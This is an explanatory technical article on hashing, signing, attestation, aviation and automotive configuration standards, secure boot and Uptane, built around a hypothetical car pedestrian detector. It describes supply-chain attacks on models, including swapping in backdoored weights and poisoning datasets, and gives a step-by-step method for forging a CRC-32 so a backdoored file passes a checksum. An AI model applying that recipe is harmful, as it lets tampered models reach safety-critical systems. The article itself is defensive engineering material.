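# Cryptographic signing, hashing and attestation of datasets and model weights

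## What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

Hashing, digital signing and attestation are cryptographic techniques for identifying computer files and recording who vouches for them. Software publishers have long used them to let customers check that a program is the one the publisher released. In machine learning, the same techniques can be applied to the dataset a model learns from and to the model's weights, the numbers it has learned by the end of training. When a model runs in a car or aircraft, regulators and accident investigators need to check that it is the one that was tested, and they may have to do so years after the engineers who trained it have left.

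### From images to a file in a car

In a hypothetical but typical case, a carmaker wants a camera system that detects pedestrians so that the car can brake for them. Its engineers build a dataset of 2 million road images, in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian. A training program feeds the images in small batches to a neural network with 25 million weights, which start as random numbers. The program compares the network's predicted boxes with the annotators' boxes, calculates an error score from the difference, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times. The final values of the weights are all that the network retains of the images.

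The training computer stores each weight in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the weights file is 100 MB. The chip in the car has less memory and works faster with shorter numbers. The engineers therefore quantize the model by rounding each weight to one of 256 levels, which fit in 8 bits, and the file shrinks to 25 MB. A compiler may rearrange the result to suit the chip, and the factory loads it into cars that will stay on the road for fifteen years. Almost none of the bytes in the 100 MB file remain in the 25 MB one, although the team that built the detector thinks of them as the same model.

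Attacks and mistakes can happen at each step of the machine learning supply chain, from collecting data to deploying a model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) gathers examples of attacks from earlier research and the news. An attacker can buy an expired web domain and replace the images that a published dataset links to, or swap a sound model for a backdoored one that behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, sabotaged internal models. Mistakes can do similar damage, such as when an engineer accidentally releases last month's file.

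Whoever receives the 25 MB file can ask four separate questions about it.

1. Is the file unaltered? The recipient compares its hash with a value from a source they trust.
2. Who approved it? The recipient checks a digital signature, with a certificate that ties the signing key to a name.
3. What process made it? The recipient reads an attestation, and has to decide whether to believe the signer.
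4. Is it any good? Cryptography is no help. A detector that fails to see children hashes and signs exactly as well as one that sees them.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, one of the standard functions, always outputs 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 characters. If one bit of the weights file changes, about half the bits of the digest change with it. For the dataset, the engineers can hash each of the 2 million images, list the results in a manifest and hash the manifest, so that a single value covers everything. (Where a dataset keeps changing, a Merkle tree, in which hashes of hashes lead up to one top value, saves most of the recomputation.)

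The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, defines a hash function H by two properties. H is one-way if, given a new digest y, nobody can feasibly find a file x with H(x) = y. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different files x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′), although such pairs must exist because a 256-bit hash has only 2²⁵⁶ digests and there is no limit to the number of files.

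NIST's *Hash Functions* gives SHA-256 a strength of 256 bits against inversion and 128 bits against collisions, which means about 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸ attempts. Collisions are easier to find because hashing N files produces about N²/2 pairs, any of which might match, so a match becomes likely once N nears 2¹²⁸. A machine that computed a trillion trillion hashes a second would still need roughly ten million years to compute that many.

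An outsider who wants to replace the approved detector has to find a second file with exactly the same digest. NIST lists resistance to this attack separately from collision resistance. For SHA-256, its strength is 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 512-bit blocks, so it falls slightly as files get longer. The 100 MB weights file has about 1.56 million blocks, so L is about 20.6 and about 235 bits of strength remain. Only collision resistance prevents an insider from preparing a good file and a bad one with the same digest, submitting the good one for approval and shipping the other. This attack is easier than the outsider's because the insider can choose both files.

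However, what counts as "infeasible" changes over time. SHA-1, an older function, has a collision strength below 80 bits. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, partly because cryptographers had found a better attack than guessing.

A hash also doesn't identify who produced it. If the carmaker puts the weights file and its digest on the same server, an intruder can replace both, and the new file will match the new digest. The recipient therefore needs a way to verify who issued the digest.

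### Signatures and certificates

A signer holds two mathematically related keys. The signer uses the private key, which stays secret, to make signatures, and can give the public key to anyone who wants to check them.

1. The release engineer computes the digest of the weights file.
2. A signing program combines the digest with the carmaker's private key and outputs a signature, a value of at most a few kilobytes.
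3. The carmaker sends out the file, the signature and a certificate containing its public key.
4. The recipient computes a fresh digest from the file that arrived, with the same hash function.
5. The recipient runs a verification program on the fresh digest, the signature and the public key. The program outputs yes or no.

RSA, one of the three methods that NIST approves in the standard, lets people check a signature without being able to make one. The signer picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n = pq, at least 2,048 bits long, with an exponent e. The private key is a second exponent k, chosen so that raising a number to the power k and then to the power e, modulo n, gives the number back. To sign a file, the signer pads its digest to a suitable length, calls the result m, and computes s = mᵏ mod n. Anyone can then compute sᵉ mod n and check that it matches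 the m computed from their copy of the file. If the file has changed, its digest gives a different m and the check fails. In practice, forging s for a new file would require k, and finding k is as hard as factoring n.

A valid signature shows that the holder of some private key signed the file, but not whose key it was. In NIST's example, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A certificate links a public key to its owner. It is a small file that contains the key and the owner's name, signed by a certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust to check identities. The recipient of the detector therefore checks the authority's signature on the certificate and the carmaker's signature on the weights. The authority's own public key has to reach the recipient by some other trusted route. In a car, the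 factory can install it. The recipient still has to trust the authority and the factory.

A valid signature shows only that the file was signed with the matching private key. It will still verify if a thief copied the key and signed with it, or if an authorised employee signed the wrong file. NIST warns that a failed check doesn't show whether the data is correct. The file may have changed, or the recipient may have used the wrong public key.

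Reports in December 2026 weakened confidence that signatures cannot be forged. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and described no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings did not apply to NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to such algorithms at once. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of many current signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already called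 for larger curves and longer RSA keys, so the new wording may reveal nothing. Hurst adds that the public text is not enough to settle the question.

Either way, the doubt concerns signatures, so the proof of who approved the file might fail. The carmaker could still detect an altered file by comparing digests, provided it had kept the original digest somewhere safe, because none of the algorithms in Valsorda's summary is a hash function. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. That looks like the sensible choice for a car that will run into the early 2040s, but it could still prove wrong. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic has become "somewhat less confident" about the long-run soundness of the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though the company knows of no practical break.

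### Attestations

Even if the signature on the detector verifies and the certificate names the carmaker's perception team, the signature doesn't show what the team meant by signing. The team may have meant that it trained the model, that the model passed its tests, or only that the file was ready for somebody else to test. According to *Software attestations*, part of SLSA, an industry framework for securing software supply chains, a signature on a bare file carries a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree separately on what it means. Each further meaning needs another set of keys.

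An attestation is a signed statement of what the signer claims about an artifact. In SLSA's model, the statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact, normally by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claims. For the detector, the subject would be the digest of the 100 MB weights file, and the predicate might record which version of the training program produced the file, on what date, and from which dataset, identified by its manifest's digest. The training server signs the statement with its own key, and it can use the same key to sign statements of any kind.

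The word "attestation" also has narrower uses. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard, describes a general way to publish signed statements so that outsiders can audit them. Its glossary quotes two definitions from US government guidance that have little in common. One defines an attestation as a signature over measurements that a device keeps in protected hardware, and the other as a declaration that something has met specified requirements. An engineer and an auditor who agree that a model "has an attestation" may therefore mean quite different documents.

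According to SLSA, the signature on an attestation "only denotes who created the attestation". The recipient can be confident that the training server signed that statement about that file, and that nobody has edited the statement since, but the signature does not show that the statement is true. An intruder who controls the server could train the detector on a doctored dataset and have the server sign a statement that names the clean one, and every check would pass. In SLSA's format for build records, a record is a claim by the system that did the building, and the recipient trusts that system to have recorded the build faithfully. Publishing the statements in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can audit, does not make them true either. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", but does hold them accountable. They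 also note that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information to be unreliable.

A true attestation can also accompany a bad model. Suppose an annotator deleted the boxes around several hundred pedestrians carrying umbrellas before the dataset was hashed. If the server is honest and names the right dataset, its attestation is accurate, but a car that uses the detector may still drive at people in the rain. Gan and Ghodsi's system has a similar limit. It hashes and signs datasets and models and checks them as they load, which covers tampering in transit, on a hub that distributes models, or on the user's own disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signers are secure, so a dataset or model poisoned before signing still receives a valid signature.

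### Safety cases

To argue that the detector is good enough, the carmaker needs a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes the ministry's standard, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), the British standards body's definition for automated vehicles, uses the phrase "acceptably safe", which implies that no system is perfectly safe. A safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The carmaker might claim that on city streets below 50 km/h the detector misses few enough pedestrians for the braking system to be acceptably safe. Its evidence might be the results on 50,000 test images not used in training. The argument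 then has to show that the test images resemble the streets, that the misses do not cluster among children or people with umbrellas, and that the file in the car is the one the engineers tested. Hashes and signatures are relevant to the last point. If the engineers tested the 100 MB file and the car runs the 25 MB one, the digests will not match, and the carmaker will need another way to connect the two files.

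## How aircraft and car standards fix the identity of software, data and weights (from 1992)

Carmakers need to match the file in the car to the file that passed the tests, a problem older than machine learning in cars. An airliner may fly for thirty years with software from many suppliers. After an accident, investigators have to find out which version each computer was running, which tests that version had passed and what had changed since the previous version. The aircraft industry keeps track of this through configuration management, in which engineers name every file, freeze the approved files as a set and record each later change.

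RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published the airborne software standard DO-178B in December 1992 and the current version, DO-178C, in December 2011. Aviation authorities accept compliance with the standard as evidence when certifying aircraft. The equivalent for cars, ISO 26262, appeared in November 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Neither standard requires a cryptographic hash or a digital signature.

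### Configuration management

Suppose the carmaker follows the aircraft rules and has approved release 1.0 of its pedestrian detector. Every file in the release has its own identifier, and together the files form a baseline that nobody may edit. Testers then find that the detector misses pedestrians under umbrellas. They file a problem report with enough detail for others to judge the effect on safety. Reviewers decide whether to fix the problem. If they approve the fix, the engineers produce release 1.1 as a new baseline, with a recorded link to the old one. A status record tracks all releases and open reports throughout this process.

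The US Federal Aviation Administration wrote the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) to show its own engineers what changed between the two versions of the standard. Under DO-178C, the change review must also assess how a change affects the requirements of the wider system, which for the detector would include the brakes. According to the tool, formal change control covers only the changes that lead from one baseline to the next, so temporary and exploratory baselines fall outside the standard. That suits machine learning teams, who may train hundreds of trial versions. But if the carmaker trained 200 detectors and kept the one that scored best on the test images, that score probably overstates how well the detector performs, and the baseline would contain no record of the other 199.

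According to *Software Configuration Management Process*, the seventh chapter of DO-178C, releases are archived so that people can duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify the product later. In practice, this means keeping copies in separate places and checking that the storage media are still readable. Load control is the last step. The technician who transfers the software into the aircraft has to confirm that it has the approved part number and is compatible with the hardware.

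The eleventh chapter of DO-178C, *Software Life Cycle Data*, assigns each record to control category 1 or 2. Tables in an annex give the minimum category for each software level, starting with level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Category 1 requires everything described above. Category 2 requires identification, traceability, retrieval and protection against unauthorised changes, but not formal baselines, problem reports or change review. The program that runs on the aircraft is always in category 1, while test results need only category 2.

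Two documents link the records. The configuration index lists what makes up the product: the program, its source code, any separate data files, the build instructions and the loading procedure. The environment index lists the tools used to build and test it, such as the compiler and operating system, with their versions. In a template from DRDO, India's defence research organisation, each software item gets a row with its name, version and checksum, and a later page has blanks for the compiler, linker and operating system. The part number identifies the software, and DO-178C itself requires the index to record an integrity check on the program only if the developer uses one.

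The car standard, ISO 26262, has similar requirements in Part 8 of *Road vehicles* (2011). Its configuration management clause aims to ensure that people can identify and reproduce every work product and the conditions under which engineers created it, and can trace the differences between versions. The change management clause requires a written request that gives the reason for a change and the exact configuration it applies to. Engineers then analyse the change's impact on safety before anyone accepts, rejects or postpones the request. ISO kept both processes in the 2018 edition.

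The 2011 text also excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. If a detector runs as its engineers built it, on a fully controlled baseline, but fails to recognise a person under an umbrella, it has not malfunctioned in that sense.

### The older relatives of trained weights

DO-178C added a category, the parameter data item, that might seem to fit weights. A parameter data item is a set of values that changes what a program does without changing the program, such as a table of fuel tank capacities for different aircraft models. The developer manages it separately, with its own identifier and entry in the configuration index. According to Zhong (2025), the developer can submit the data for certification either as part of the onboard software or as an independent configuration with its own planning, development and verification.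 The second option would suit a carmaker that wanted to update the weights without changing the program.

Verification is the difficult part. A paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, quotes the two verification objectives in full and explains how they differ. One requires the developer to show that each data element has "the correct value", is consistent with the others and fits the attributes in the requirements. The other, which applies only to the three most critical software levels, requires evidence that verification has covered every element. The group suggests that a developer could record which test checks which element.

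An engineer can check a tank capacity against a drawing, but no drawing gives the correct value for any of the detector's 25 million weights. If the network were retrained from different random numbers, its weights would have different values and it might work just as well. The coverage objective, by contrast, fails because it is too easy to meet. Nearly all the weights are used to process every image, so a single test image "covers" almost all of them but provides hardly any evidence that they are right.

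DO-178C allows developers to verify a parameter file separately from the program that reads it. In its comparison, the FAA warns its engineers to confirm that the developer has met every condition for doing so. One condition is that the developer can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. For a neural network, that behaviour is the output for every possible image. The parameter file category therefore works for identifying weights and controlling changes to them, but its verification rules assume that a person chose the values for a reason.

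ISO 26262 has a similar category, calibration data, which engineers apply after they have built the software. Examples are an engine's idle speed and the code for left-hand or right-hand steering. The standard requires engineers to specify the valid values and how they depend on one another. It also requires them to detect unintended changes to safety-related values, using plausibility checks, a second stored copy or error-detecting codes. Weights again fit the definition, but the checks suit them less well. A range check would catch a weight of 40,000 in a network whose weights all lie between −1 and 1, but it would miss any wrong value within that range.

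Aeronautical databases resemble training datasets more than model weights. They hold the positions of runways, beacons and obstacles, and navigation databases normally change every 28 days. DO-200B, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-76A, replaced a 1998 standard for processing them. Each organisation in the chain, from the surveyor to the airline, has to define the accuracy, resolution, completeness and timeliness it needs, trace the data to its origin and show that its own processing does not corrupt it. A regulator can approve a supplier's process instead of certifying each new issue from scratch.

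A carmaker could manage its image collection in much the same way, since the images also come from many sources and the labels need constant correction. Labels, unlike weights, can be checked individually against what they describe. An annotator can reopen an image and see whether there is a box around the pedestrian, just as a surveyor can measure a runway again. Following DO-200B would not establish whether the collection covers enough situations, such as pedestrians carrying umbrellas, even if all 2 million images were correctly labelled.

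### Why checksums seemed enough

The industry usually protected all these kinds of data with a checksum. The FAA advisory circular *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (2015) describes checksums and cyclic redundancy codes (CRCs) as the main methods used to detect errors in digital data. It covers errors in which bits flip or shift because of signal noise, electromagnetic interference or a stray particle striking a chip.

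A simple checksum adds up the bytes of a file. A CRC treats the file's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder, which is 32 bits long in the common CRC-32. The circular cites a research report, *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), which calculates how much protection these checks give. If corruption scrambles the data at random, a k-bit check misses it with probability 1/2ᵏ, whatever the method, or about once in 4.3 billion cases for 32 bits.

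Koopman and colleagues test the number on a hypothetical autopilot. Its control panel sends altitude changes to the computers in 64-byte messages, 20 times a second, and an undetected error could put the aircraft at the wrong height and cause a collision. The limit is one such error per billion flight hours. If one bit in every 100 million is wrong, a message has about a 5 in a million chance of corruption, and the panel sends 72,000 messages an hour. An ideal 16-bit check would let through about 6 × 10⁻⁶ errors an hour, thousands of times the limit. An ideal 32-bit check would let through about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour, less than a tenth of the limit.

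A well-chosen CRC does better than these odds on the errors that noise usually causes. In the same example, a suitable 10-bit CRC is enough because it detects every one- or two-bit error, and three wrong bits would occur in one message less than once in a hundred billion hours. On the detector's 25 MB file, CRC-32 would detect any one or two flipped bits among the 200 million. A cryptographic hash isn't guaranteed to detect such small errors, but the odds of it missing one are negligible.

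Inspectors also used CRCs to establish identity. Koopman and colleagues cite an FAA order on software approval that lists a matching CRC as one way to confirm that an aircraft has the right part number and version, and suggests checking it before and after maintenance. But the calculations assume that errors are random and independent, and even a complicated chip between the sender and receiver can break that assumption by producing patterned errors. One of the report's "deadly sins" is using a checksum as "body armor" for a safety argument without choosing an accurate model of the faults.

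An attacker breaks it completely. Stigge, Plötz and colleagues (2006), in *Reversing CRC*, give methods for altering data so that it produces any CRC the person doing it chooses. They rely on the fact that a CRC is linear. Leaving aside some fixed starting and finishing patterns, which cancel out, for any file A and any pattern of changes D of the same length

crc(A ⊕ D) = crc(A) ⊕ crc(D),

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the first value wherever the second has a 1. The effect of a change on the CRC therefore depends only on the change, and not on the rest of the file. To replace the approved 25 MB file with a backdoored one, an attacker could do the following.

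1. Compute crc(D), where D marks every bit that differs between the two files.
2. Pick 32 consecutive weights in the new file and work out how the CRC would change if the lowest bit of each one flipped.
3. Solve 32 linear equations to find which of those flips together cancel crc(D).
4. Make the flips. The backdoored file now has the approved file's CRC.

With CRC-32, the equations always have a solution, which an ordinary laptop can find in a fraction of a second. Each flip moves a weight by one of its 256 levels, and at most 32 of the 25 million weights change, so the backdoor almost certainly survives. SHA-256 has no such structure for an attacker to use.

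Specialists knew about the weakness by 1993, when DO-178B was less than a year old. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *The CRC-32 Checksum (crc32)* reproduces part of an internet standard from that year that calls CRC-32 "neither keyed nor collision-proof" and advises against using it. The likelier reason aviation stayed with checksums is that software then came on floppy disks and CDs with signed paperwork, and a technician loaded it in a hangar. Anyone able to swap the disk could probably have damaged the aircraft in simpler ways.

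### Signed software parts

That reasoning weakened once airlines began to receive software over networks. AIA's *Software Distribution Security White Paper* (2020), from the US Aerospace Industries Association, describes connected aircraft with a mix of security mechanisms, whose operators can reprogram flight-critical components by several routes, including wireless ones. Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security*, from a firm that tests systems by attacking them, reports that most of the devices that load software into aircraft use an old protocol, ARINC 615, which checks files for corruption but doesn't verify who sent them. Later aircraft such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 support signatures and certificates.

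ARINC 835 is the aviation industry's guidance for signing "loadable software parts", the packages that maintenance crews install. ARINC's *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2014) set out separate processes for Airbus and Boeing aircraft, which suggests that each manufacturer had already built its own. The current edition (2025) still collects the manufacturers' solutions but encourages them to standardise, partly to reduce costs. The same signature protects a part whether it is delivered by disc, laptop or radio link. Adoption has been gradual, and AIA's *Software Distribution Security White Paper* (2022) made ARINC 835 signatures the first phase of a longer plan.

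A signature closes the gap left by the CRC, but it doesn't replace the older controls. If a manufacturer withdraws a part because of a dangerous fault, the part still carries a valid signature. Unless the manufacturer has revoked that signature, a technician can learn only from the part number and the configuration records that the part shouldn't be loaded.

### A baseline for the pedestrian detector

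If the carmaker used DO-178C's more detailed lists for its detector, it would find some items named and would have to infer others. The table is based on the assumption that the carmaker manages the 25 MB file as a parameter data item.

| Item | What the carmaker keeps | Standing in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 2 million images and a manifest of their digests | Interpretation: no category for training data |
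| Labels | The boxes and the annotators' instructions | Interpretation |
| Splits | Lists of images for training, tuning and testing | Test cases named; the rest interpretation |
| Preprocessing code | Source code that crops and rescales the images | Named as source code if it runs in the vehicle; otherwise interpretation |
| Seeds | Starting values of the random number generators | Interpretation, as part of the build instructions |
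| Framework and driver versions | Training framework, graphics driver, compiler, operating system | Named, as tools in the environment index |
| Training configuration | Batch size, size of each adjustment, number of cycles | Interpretation, as part of the build instructions |
| Weights | The 100 MB and 25 MB files, with digests | 25 MB file named, as parameter data; 100 MB file interpretation |
| Test results | The output for each of the 50,000 test images | Named, as verification results |

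ISO 26262 names even fewer of the items in the nine rows, but its aim of making every work product reproducible arguably covers them all, since an engineer would need nearly all of them to retrain the detector. Later documents written with machine learning in mind, such as ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and the European aviation regulator's guidance, cover data more directly.

The inferred rows contain most of what determines the detector's behaviour, including the split between training and test images. Cameras record many frames a second, so two consecutive images of a street are almost identical. If one were used for training and the other for testing, the detector's test score would be inflated by a scene it had practically memorised. An auditor can find such pairs from the lists of images in each split, but not from the program, the tool versions and a good test score alone.

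DO-178C would allow the carmaker to keep the test results in the weaker control category. That seems too lax for a detector, because no specification defines the correct value of each weight and most of the evidence for its safety comes from the tests. The results should also include the digest of the file that the engineers tested. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether a miss rate of, say, 2% was measured on the 100 MB file or on the 25 MB file used in the car. The carmaker can then list all nine items in one signed manifest.

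### Retraining from the baseline

DO-178C requires a conformity review before release. According to the FAA's comparison, reviewers must establish that both the program and its parameter data files can be regenerated from the archive, and the FAA's engineer would typically choose to watch. This test is demanding but reasonable for an ordinary program, because the same compiler, settings and source code should produce the same program, apart from details such as embedded dates.

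Regenerating the detector means training it again, and the result may not match the original even if the carmaker has kept every row of the table. The seeds reproduce the random starting weights and the order of the images, but not the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. That order can change the result because each sum is rounded. Near 100 million, the 32-bit format can store only multiples of 8, so adding 3 to 100,000,000 rounds back to 100,000,000, and adding another 3 has no effect either. Adding the two 3s first gives 6, and the total then rounds to 100,000,008.

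A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish, which can vary from run to run. After one training cycle, a few weights differ in their last bit. Each later cycle builds on these differences, which can grow over many thousands of cycles until the two detectors give different results for some pedestrians. Their digests won't match even if the detectors behave alike.

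Engineers can force many operations into a fixed order, though this usually slows them down. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a setting for this, but its developers do not promise identical results across versions or types of hardware. A carmaker that wanted to repeat the training in 2040 might therefore have to keep both the original software and the original machines in working order. Repeating the much shorter conversion from 100 MB to 25 MB is a more realistic goal.

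It is safer for the carmaker to treat the archived weights as the master copy, with duplicates in several places and a signed digest, and to use the training records to investigate faults and prepare later releases. If every copy were lost, the carmaker could train a replacement from the same baseline, but the old test results would not apply to it. The replacement would need a new identifier, a change review and its own test on the 50,000 images.

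## Secure boot and signed over-the-air updates in vehicles (from 2009)

An archived digest identifies the detector the carmaker approved, but a car will run whatever file is in its memory. Carmakers took that risk more seriously after July 2015, when security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection while a journalist drove it on a highway.

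### The Jeep attack

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) showed that an attacker could send false messages over the internal network of an unmodified 2014 Jeep without first getting close to it. Researchers had been sending such messages in cars since 2010, but critics had objected that an attacker would need to get close to the car first.

An open port on the Jeep's entertainment system let the researchers run commands on its main chip over the mobile network. This chip had no direct link to the network that carries commands to the brakes and steering, but it could load new firmware onto a neighbouring chip that had one. The neighbouring chip did not check firmware for a signature, so the researchers loaded a modified version that passed on their commands.

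All modern cars rely on a broadcast network called CAN (Foster, 2015). Ordinary CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, so the brake controller could not distinguish the researchers' commands from genuine ones. Fiat Chrysler, then Jeep's owner, recalled well over a million vehicles to install a patch (Hackaday, *Car Security Experts Dump All Their Research and Vulnerabilities Online*, 2017). A signature check on the neighbouring chip would have stopped the attack at that step, although the open port would still have let intruders into the entertainment system.

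### Security hardware in the controller

The hardware for such a check already existed. In 2009, a group of German carmakers published the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE), a specification for a small security unit on the same chip as a controller's main processor. The unit stores secret keys and encrypts data with AES-128, a standard cipher. The main processor can use a key through the unit but cannot read the key itself.

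SHE can protect firmware with a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from a file and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't adjust an altered file to match its MAC, although they could adjust it to match a CRC. But the same key both makes and checks the MAC, so anyone who extracts the key can forge MACs. Public-key signatures avoid this problem but need far more computation.

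EVITA, a European research project whose partners included BMW, Bosch and Infineon, looked for a compromise between security and cost. EVITA (2013) specified three classes of hardware security module (HSM), all on the same chip as the controller. Apvrille, El Khayari and colleagues (2010), in *Secure Automotive On-Board Electronics Network Architecture*, describe what each was for:

- The full HSM protects communication with other cars and roadside equipment. It has dedicated hardware for public-key signatures, and its designers wanted it to stay secure for at least 20 years.
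- The medium HSM protects messages between controllers. It can perform public-key operations in software where speed doesn't matter.
- The light HSM protects messages to and from sensors and actuators, and needs only symmetric cryptography, the kind SHE uses.

The computer that runs the pedestrian detector would need at least a medium HSM to check signed updates itself. A full HSM would be better because it could check them faster.

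### From the first instruction to the weights

In secure boot, each piece of software checks the next one before running it. The *EB zentur infosheet* (2022) from Elektrobit, an automotive software supplier, presents the hardware security module (HSM) as the entry point to this process.

1. The chip starts with code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. The factory has also stored a key, or the hash of a key, in the chip.
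2. The read-only code checks the bootloader, a small program that loads the rest of the software, and runs it only if the check passes.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system and the detection program.
4. The detection program checks the 25 MB weights file, the preprocessing settings and the thresholds before it loads them.

A team could easily omit step 4, because boot tools traditionally deal with programs and the weights are data. An approved detection program would then load a backdoored weights file without raising an error. The bootloader could check the weights instead, which would protect them even if the detection program's own check had a bug.

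The whole chain depends on the read-only code, since nothing checks it. If that code contains a mistake, the carmaker may have to replace the chip, and a leaked boot key can cause similar trouble. Secure boot checks the weights only as the computer loads them, so it would miss later corruption in working memory.

### How long the check takes

The computer has to repeat these checks each time the car starts, and a driver may pull away within seconds. Infineon's *Vehicle communication* (2018) gives a speed of 62 MB per second for computing MACs on the company's AURIX TC3xx chips with Elektrobit's software, or 16.2 milliseconds for 1 MB. At that rate

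25 MB × 16.2 ms/MB ≈ 0.4 seconds,

100 MB × 16.2 ms/MB ≈ 1.6 seconds.

These are the manufacturer's figures for MACs. A controller can check the weights with SHA-256 and a public-key signature when it installs them, then have the HSM compute a MAC with its own secret key and check only the MAC at later starts. Checking the signature again would add little time, because Infineon reports more than 100 signature checks per second and the signature covers only the digest.

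These estimates are rough, since the TC3xx has too little built-in memory to hold even the 25 MB file. A camera system would use a larger chip, probably with faster cryptography, but it might have to read the weights from slower external memory. Either way, the weights are likely to take longer to check than the rest of the safety software. A 2 MB brake program would take 32 milliseconds at Infineon's rate.

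The carmaker could save time by checking a random tenth of the weights at each start, but that check would miss a single altered block nine times out of ten. It would be safer to start the brakes first and keep the detector off until the computer has checked the whole file. Newer chips make this easier. According to eeNews Europe's *Infineon and ETAS optimize next generation microcontroller security*, the AURIX TC4x series can run cryptographic operations in parallel and give separate applications their own boot sequences.

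### Uptane

Secure boot that checks only signatures would still accept last year's detector, because its signature remains valid. The update system has to get the current release into the car, and attackers can also target the update server. If the carmaker kept a single signing key on that server, an intruder could sign any file for the whole fleet.

The Update Framework (TUF), which researchers introduced in 2010 for software on ordinary computers, reduces this risk by dividing authority among several keys. It is meant to protect users even if attackers obtain the repository or some of the signing keys. Justin Cappos, who helped create TUF, said in eWeek's *How The Update Framework Improves Security of Software Updates* that "we're assuming that parts of your infrastructure will become compromised".

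Uptane adapts TUF to cars. A car contains dozens of controllers, some too weak to check many signatures, and carmakers need to choose updates for individual vehicles. Uptane became a formal standard in July 2019, and version 2.1.0 followed in June 2023.

Under the Uptane standard, a carmaker runs two repositories. The image repository holds every approved file, called an image, and signed metadata about each. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The director repository is an automated service that chooses which images each car should install and signs instructions for that car on demand. Its keys must be online, where they are easier to steal.

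Each repository has four roles. A role is a person or machine with its own keys and its own type of metadata to sign.

| Role | What it signs | Main attack its metadata helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, including replacements for stolen keys | Arbitrary software: an intruder signs a backdoored detector with a revoked key |
| Targets | The name, size and hashes of each image | Arbitrary software: an intruder swaps the file during delivery |
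| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets files | Mix-and-match: an intruder combines parts of different releases |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot file | Freeze: an intruder keeps presenting last year's release as the latest |

All four kinds of metadata have version numbers and expiry dates. A car rejects any file with a lower version number than the one it already has, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known fault (a rollback attack). It also rejects expired files, so an intruder can't replay an old Timestamp file forever. Checking expiry dates requires a trustworthy clock. An attacker who blocks the connection can still keep the old software in place, but the car can detect that its metadata has expired.

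To update the detector with full verification, the car and the carmaker's servers follow these steps.

1. The car's Primary, the computer that collects updates for the others, sends the director a signed list of the software on each controller.
2. The director looks up the car in its inventory, works out which images are compatible and signs instructions for that car.
3. The Primary checks the time and the director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets metadata, in that order.
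4. It repeats these checks on the image repository's metadata.
5. It confirms that both repositories list the same length and hashes for the new detector, along with any release counter and hardware identifiers that the carmaker has chosen to match.
6. It downloads the image, checks its hashes and passes it to the camera computer, which makes its own checks before installing it.

An intruder who controls the director can't introduce a backdoored detector, because the image repository has never signed one. The intruder could still pick an approved but unsuitable image, so Uptane recommends putting hardware identifiers and release counters in both sets of metadata. An intruder who controls only the image repository can't order any car to install anything. Uptane may not protect a car from an intruder who controls both repositories and their keys.

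Controllers with little computing power may use partial verification, in which they check the time and only the director's Targets metadata. If an attacker stole the director's key and also took over the Primary, such a controller could accept any software. A camera computer that can run a neural network has enough power for full verification, so the carmaker has little reason to use partial verification on it.

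Uptane does not address malware already inside a trusted package or attacks on the system that built the package, so a car would still install a detector that someone had poisoned before it was signed.

### Updating the pedestrian detector

To fix the problem with umbrellas, the carmaker retrains the detector for release 1.1. The new weights depend on the code that prepares each image and on the thresholds that determine when the car brakes. In release 1.0, the detector typically gives a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.8, and the car brakes above 0.7. In release 1.1, the typical score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. A car that receives the new weights but keeps the old threshold will fail to brake for most pedestrians, even though every file has a valid signature.

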